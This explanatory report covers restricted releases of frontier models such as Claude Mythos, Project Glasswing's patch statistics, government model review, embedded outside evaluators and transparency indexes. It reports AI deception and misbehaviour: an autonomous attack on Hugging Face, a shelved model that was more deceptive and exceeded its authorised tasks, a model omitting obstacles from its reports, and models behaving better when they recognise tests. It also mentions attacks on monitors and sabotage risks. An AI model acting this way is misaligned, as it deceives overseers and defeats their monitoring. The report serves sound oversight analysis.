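Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February. Results during training had suggested that it would be very capable, so the company first spent 24 hours checking that it would not damage internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Anthropic described these steps in a system card of about 245 pages, published on 7 April. It was the company's first system card for a model that it was not making generally available.

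Anthropic said in a footnote that its safety framework did not require the restriction. The company had concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low, and it restricted the model mainly because of the model's hacking skills. A law such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, would therefore not have prevented a general release.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model. Its twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but only for security work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

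### Why defenders went first

A model that can find software flaws can help owners fix them or attackers exploit them. Anthropic expected other developers to build models of similar strength soon, and feared that some would be less careful about who used them. If the owners of widely used software fixed its flaws before then, attackers would have fewer to exploit.

The restricted release resembles responsible disclosure in computer security, a comparison that the EFF had rejected for GPT-2. The comparison fits Mythos Preview better because software companies can release patches. But the plan works only if maintainers write the patches, and users install them, before attackers get a similar model.

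### Independent tests of the model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

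Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a month later a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. The networks had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended ones.

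Anthropic also tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

Anthropic said that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any server running the operating system OpenBSD. The programmer Simon Willison checked this claim in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He found what appeared to be the fix, dated 25 March, in OpenBSD's public records, and the surrounding code was as old as Anthropic had said.

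### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the end of the head start

On 9 June Anthropic launched one new model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, and the system passed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. The other form, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the users of Mythos 5 as a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

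VKTR reported that Anthropic also required all traffic on both models to be stored for 30 days, partly to catch attempts to bypass the safeguards across several requests.

On 22 May, eighteen days before the launch, Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Anthropic promised a general release once it had developed "far stronger safeguards". It either finished them in under three weeks or had already done much of the work when it published the report.

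OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also dates from April. AISI had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The newer version of Mythos Preview still did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests. Anthropic had been right that other companies would soon have comparable models, but that left defenders little time.

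Open-weight models took longer to catch up. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July, did worse on The Last Ones than Mythos Preview had in April. Defenders therefore had nine weeks before Anthropic released a comparable model with safeguards to the public, and more than three and a half months before anyone could download a similarly strong model that lacked effective safeguards.

### Whether defenders used the time

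The best public evidence concerns open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search this software for flaws, and publishes the totals on a dashboard. It also keeps a public ledger listing each flaw it has reported or plans to report.

On 9 November VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed the ledger. VulnCheck is a security company that sells data about software flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down its count. The ledger had 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. That left 5,276 flaws:

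- 217 that the ledger marked as fixed
- 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers
- 193 that it had not yet reported

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. Anthropic's dashboard shows a higher rate for the same date, with patches for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, but KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that the ledger marked only 217 of those 629 as fixed.

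Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of a flaw, which may explain some of the difference. The delay can't easily explain all of it, because the dashboard already listed 421 patched flaws in early September, and the 45 days had passed for nearly all of them by November.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
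|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | – |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The May figures for reports and patches survive in a copy of the dashboard's text on the website of Openwall (2026), an open-source security project. The September figures come from VulnCheck's previous analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

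The choice of count matters most for the trend. VulnCheck emphasised that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but the dashboard gained 208. A recent surge in reports also lowers both percentages for November. Anthropic sent more than half of its reports after early September, so maintainers had not yet had the usual 90 days to fix those. Yet even if all 629 patches were for the roughly 2,300 older reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 27% of them.

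Human review and patching limited how quickly flaws could be fixed. A high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 possible flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports (63%) to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Waiting for review also delayed reports, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

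Unchecked reports leave more work for maintainers. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic because they did not describe security flaws. They had confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic's dashboard nevertheless lists a "true positive rate" of 94.2%.

Both results can be accurate. The dashboard's rate covers only findings reviewed by outside firms, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also tended to overstate severity. Among flaws with ratings from both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that seriously.

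The ledger omits flaws that Glasswing partners find in their own software, where the head start seems to have achieved more. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the ledger lists as fixed for all open-source projects combined. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found over ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, but did not say how many they had fixed. Companies can assign paid engineers to fix their own code, while volunteers have to find time for the work.

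Part of the improvement in security would have been possible without Glasswing. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which, unlike Mythos Preview, was generally available.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had used their head start to repair the flaws before attackers learned of them, so the figure isn't evidence for either explanation over the other.

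### Objections to the restriction

Critics complained that they had to take most of Anthropic's claims on trust. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the model was finding many flaws but almost none had a patch, and that something about the data seemed "fishy". Anthropic had a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers.

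Anthropic tried to make later checks possible by publishing hashes, which are fixed-length strings of characters that a formula produces from a text. For each flaw, it publishes the hash of a description first and the description itself after the time for repairs has passed. Anyone can then run the formula on the description and compare the results. Changing even one word would produce a different hash, so a match shows that Anthropic had already written the description when it published the hash. A match does not show that the flaw is real or serious. For that, outsiders still depend on maintainers and on testers such as AISI.

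Another objection was that a private company had decided whose software to protect first. Most of the launch partners were large American companies, and several sell security products. Their smaller competitors faced the same attackers without access to the model.

Anthropic argued that fixing its partners' software also protects the billions of people who depend on it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries before launching Mythos 5, and security teams and life scientists can now apply for access. This wider access answers part of the objection, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

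The programme's funding also favoured finding flaws over fixing them. The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations to open-source groups. Partners could also use the model to write patches, but volunteers still had to judge and install them. More money for maintainers might have reduced the number of unfixed flaws more than further searches did.

Warning that a model is dangerous also attracts attention to it. Critics had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2, and VulnCheck wondered whether Glasswing was an "overhyped marketing campaign". Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but he expected Anthropic's caution to prove justified. He cited maintainers of Linux and curl who had noticed a sharp improvement in AI-written security reports before the announcement. He thought giving trusted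 teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off, even though he could not use the model.

AISI's tests support Willison's view of the model's abilities. The restriction could be both prudent and good publicity, and Anthropic's motives don't affect whether the flaws were real. The evidence for the programme's benefits is weaker, because its success depended on the flaws being repaired, and Anthropic's published figures show that repairs to open-source software were slow.

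### The executive order and the withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Under the order, security agencies would build a classified test of hacking ability, and a developer could ask whether its unreleased model was strong enough to qualify for the programme (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*).

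The order described the programme as voluntary and ruled out using it to create a mandatory licence. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing or new law.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the action as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline, which left the defenders Mythos 5 was meant to help without it for nearly three weeks. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, with Mythos 5 returning for a set of American organisations.

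The legal basis was doubtful. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But an essay in the Harvard Law Review called these rules a strained fit, because a model's future answers do not exist yet and the Commerce Department has said that "potential access" is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

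Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, criticised the government for acting through a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts. He also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month for letting the government block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Amodei had also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's supporters were suspicious of the administration's motives because it was already in a legal fight with the company over the military's use of its models.

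### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of trusted partners. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a limited preview. OpenAI gave the government the participants' names. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted the arrangement but did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

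In April, Anthropic chose who could use its most powerful model. By July, the Trump administration was deciding which companies got early access to frontier models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

This moved the choice from a company to elected officials but did not make it more open. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an opaque, "almost vibes-based system".

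### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the government now has a "de facto" licensing system. He used that phrase in the title of his October article for Lawfare, a site about law and national security (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). His earlier piece for the Center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, sets out the argument in more detail. In his view, no single step creates a licence, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to a request it could officially refuse.

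Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the withdrawal of Fable and the restriction of GPT-5.6 as evidence that the voluntary programme is really a system of compulsory approval.

The June events gave developers good reason to treat government approval as necessary, even though the administration can answer that its order disclaims licensing and that OpenAI agreed to the delay. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. A government may need to act quickly if it discovers that a model on sale is dangerous.

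The arrangement is worse for developers than an ordinary licence in that they can't read the requirements. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to court review and mandatory disclosure.

### How much of the framework is public

The June order is public, but the framework that puts it into practice is not. Officials announced around the beginning of August that they had finished it, but they would not say what is in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

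Outsiders know the scope of the government review mainly from unnamed sources. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It exempts American open-weight models, although their developers can't withdraw them after release. If an open model matched the best closed ones, its risks would give more reason to review it, but in July AISI had estimated that open models were still some months behind in hacking.

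The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the White House's cyber office refused to release the key documents, despite a September agreement between the two sides (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

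The office withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, but had to provide an index describing them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The framework's official text is therefore not public.

The government may also be publishing less about the models it tests. In June the administration reportedly told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop issuing public reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI, the department's testing centre, and AISI still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any halt did not cover every model. But if the results for American models stay secret, outsiders will not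 be able to tell whether the government restricted a model because of its test results or for political reasons.

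## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access to a developer's models and staff is similar to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A month later OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations. Before then, outsiders had mostly tested models remotely and shortly before release.

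### Testing just before a launch

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and has worked with OpenAI, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside tests often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Some evaluators had more than 20 working days, while others had less than a week. According to a comment by Sato, a METR employee, METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the model's launch.

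METR's test of Claude Mythos 5, published the day the model launched in June 2026, shows how little a short test can settle. METR (2026) had API access and a little extra information from Anthropic. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 did too well on the tasks to show where its limits were, and METR had no harder ones ready. METR concluded, partly from what Anthropic had told it, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

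Developers also controlled what testers could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the outputs of unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI gave some testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the models' raw reasoning. It offered to pay all testers regardless of what they found, though some declined.

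METR had already gone further at Anthropic by reviewing the company's own risk reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Readers of the public report alone would probably not have noticed the missing answer.

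The same spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks of AI agents used inside the companies.

### What changed in September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models. For example, an outsider with API access can't find out whether the company monitors every agent its staff run.

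That September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a company might prefer outside evaluation to publishing more. Some safety-relevant information would help attackers or competitors if it were published, but an evaluator can examine it and publish a reasoned conclusion. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, so it is very important that the evaluator is free to disagree with the company in public.

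### The terms of the agreements

Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions, which it described as narrow. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

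OpenAI announced its agreements with outside evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the evaluators describe the terms from their side: Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's.

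| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | A few models and their raw reasoning; selected tests and records |
| Scope | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
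| Payment | None for the first assessment, but free use of models | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff say | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
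| Duration | Ongoing; the first assessment took 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December |

All three evaluators can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that limit what Apollo can publish from conversations. This limit could matter a great deal. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate proof, such as a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

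METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work.

Altman's promise was broader than these agreements. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that there are no standards for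 such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment for early 2027.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its first report from inside Anthropic on 5 November, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

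METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One index of test scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

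Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the narrow redactions it had described in October. However, work on the assessment had begun two months before that announcement. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

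The same work exposed a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the factor might plausibly exceed two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but without METR nobody outside the company would have known how close the estimate was to two.

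In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had published a separate study of OpenAI on 22 October. According to METR's list of publications, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the four evaluators appears to have published findings from the November agreements by early December, when Transluce was only due to start.

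### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties could not legally audit a client. Gyges also argued that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

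The objection about staffing has some merit. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a person-year, spent on a company whose methods change monthly. Apollo's six people could put in up to two person-years over four months if they are all full-time, though on a narrower subject. METR is less exposed to financial pressure, since it took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment and by August had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

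METR's reports so far appear independent, since it criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and its wording in November. But both times it agreed with the company that the risk was low. A harder test will come when an evaluator concludes that a risk is high and the company wants to go ahead anyway. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits, which a company cannot simply cancel.

Giving outsiders access also creates risks for the developer, because an evaluator that holds secrets from several competing developers is an attractive target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believed that the attackers had reached nothing sensitive.

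### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

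OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra. The public therefore has a company official's short explanation and a newspaper's account, but not the tests, the scores or the standard that the model failed to meet. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model.

Without press coverage, the public might not have learned that OpenAI had shelved a model. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a model, so OpenAI did not have to publish one for this model. If its staff used the model, OpenAI's regular summaries to the state had to cover any catastrophic risk from that use, but those summaries are not public. Customers would have seen only that the version number went from 6 to 6.2. OpenAI could still have disclosed what happened voluntarily. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements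 were slowing its releases.

Embedded evaluators would not necessarily fill this gap. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. If it found the problems reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, its full findings would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Shelving the model suggests that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, which is reassuring. But the public can't judge how strict the standard is if it sees scores only from models that passed. A card for a failed model would show which results OpenAI considers unacceptable.

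### What the GPT-6.2 Astra results are worth

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November with a system card. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Readers got far more detail about this model than about the one OpenAI had rejected.

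OpenAI also reported in the card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. This makes good results harder to interpret because, as Apollo Research points out, a deceptive model that can recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards.

A developer could mistake a model's improved ability to recognise tests for an improvement in safety. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it does not recognise as tests and in 1% of those it does. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 5.5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, although the model's behaviour in real use has not changed.

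Experiments suggest that models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that signs of this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed the awareness and decreased when they added it. Hobbhahn heads Apollo, which sells its expertise in this area, but developers have published similar observations about their own models.

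The November results still have value. An unfavourable result, such as the omissions about missing files, is hard to explain as a model behaving better than usual. Tests of ability are also less affected, unless a model has a reason to do badly. The reassuring results about honesty and obedience, which outsiders most need to be able to trust, lose the most value.

Embedded evaluators can help here because they can examine records of real work. Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models tried to subvert controls during internal use, when they had less reason to think they were being tested. An outsider with only API access has to invent a situation, which the model may recognize as a test.

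### Why release may be the wrong moment

Most disclosure rules apply when a model reaches the public, but a company's own staff usually start using it earlier. Anthropic's employees began using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company published the model's system card. During internal use, a model could sabotage safety research, put hidden flaws into code or corrupt its successor's training data. Thieves could also steal its weights. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not an adequate way to manage these risks.

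Tying a report to a launch also puts pressure on the people who write it. Every day of delay can cost a company sales, so if a safety review is the last thing holding up the launch, managers have a reason to want it finished quickly, and reviewers have less time to investigate a strange result. The problem would be worse if companies had to finish a report before any internal use, because that would delay research as well.

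A regular report, for example every three months, would separate the review from the launch schedule and could cover models that the developer never releases. But a new model may be in use for months before the next report. This matters less when models improve slowly, because the last report is still roughly accurate. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, three months now bring about as much progress as six months used to, so a quarterly report goes out of date sooner.

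### A proposal for internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) sets out what such reports could contain. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both address internal use, but neither specifies in detail what companies should disclose about it. The proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, creating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can also use it.

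The suggested disclosures fall into four groups:

- Capabilities: scores on a few tests of AI research and programming, and the share of internal computing that goes to these models.
- Usage: what work the models do, how long they run without human direction, and how much of their work on the training system an expert reviews.
- Safety measures: how the company monitors the models, whether it has tried to fool its own monitors, and how the models score on tests for misalignment.
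- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it does when a model behaves worryingly.

Companies would update the test scores after each major internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

The main objection to publishing this information is that some of it would help competitors. A jump in internal computing could reveal a new training run months before a launch, and might push rivals to speed up their own research. Details of the monitoring could also help a misaligned model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish only summaries, delay some facts, and give sensitive details privately to regulators or trusted evaluators. They accept that this wouldn't remove every drawback, since the regulators or evaluators may dislike what they find.

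There are still reasons to keep release as one trigger. Everyone can see when a model comes out, so a missing report is obvious, as Google and xAI found in 2025. Internal use has no such clear date, because a model changes constantly during training and a few researchers may try a version for an afternoon. Public release also brings risks that internal use does not, since millions of strangers can try to misuse the model. If the weights are open, release is the developer's last chance to stop. Once a model is out, people can test it and compare what they find with the company's report.

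These reasons support requiring a report at release, but they don't justify making it the only one. A release report is best suited to covering misuse by the public, while regular reports are better suited to covering risks inside the company. California already requires both. If companies had to report only when they released a model, they could avoid scrutiny by keeping their strongest models to themselves, which could encourage secrecy.

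Under the proposal, a report would have included GPT-6.1 Astra's results on misalignment tests, at least in summary, if OpenAI's researchers had used the model for their work. The proposal would not have covered the model if OpenAI had shelved it without using it, so a public account was not guaranteed.

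## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and public trust

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their flagship models. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The researchers do not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December.

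The scores measure how much companies disclose, but not whether the information is accurate. They also don't measure whether disclosure makes people trust a company more, and there is little direct evidence on that question.

### How a company earns points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern how the company built the model, including its data, computing power and costs. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it deals with misuse.

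The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, answering each indicator. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined, and the index does not score them. For six important companies that sent no report, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could correct or add to the record before the scores became final.

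The "data size" indicator covers how much data the company used to build the model. The rules of the first two editions, which appear in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*, required an amount in suitable units for each type of data, to one significant figure, such as "four trillion tokens."

To earn the point for "risks evaluation", a company must test the model's risks before release and publish the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did. Google published its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out, which would have been too late to earn the point.

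A company earns the "train-test overlap" point if it has measured how much of its test material also appears in the training data. With such overlap, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, cite a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. They found that 9 of 30 developers reported the overlap. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index earned the point.

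### The scores in 2025

IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, came second with 72, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs third with 66. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The table shows the share of available points that seven of the companies earned in five areas.

| Company and model | Total score | Data sources | Computing | Model information | Risks | Monitoring after release |
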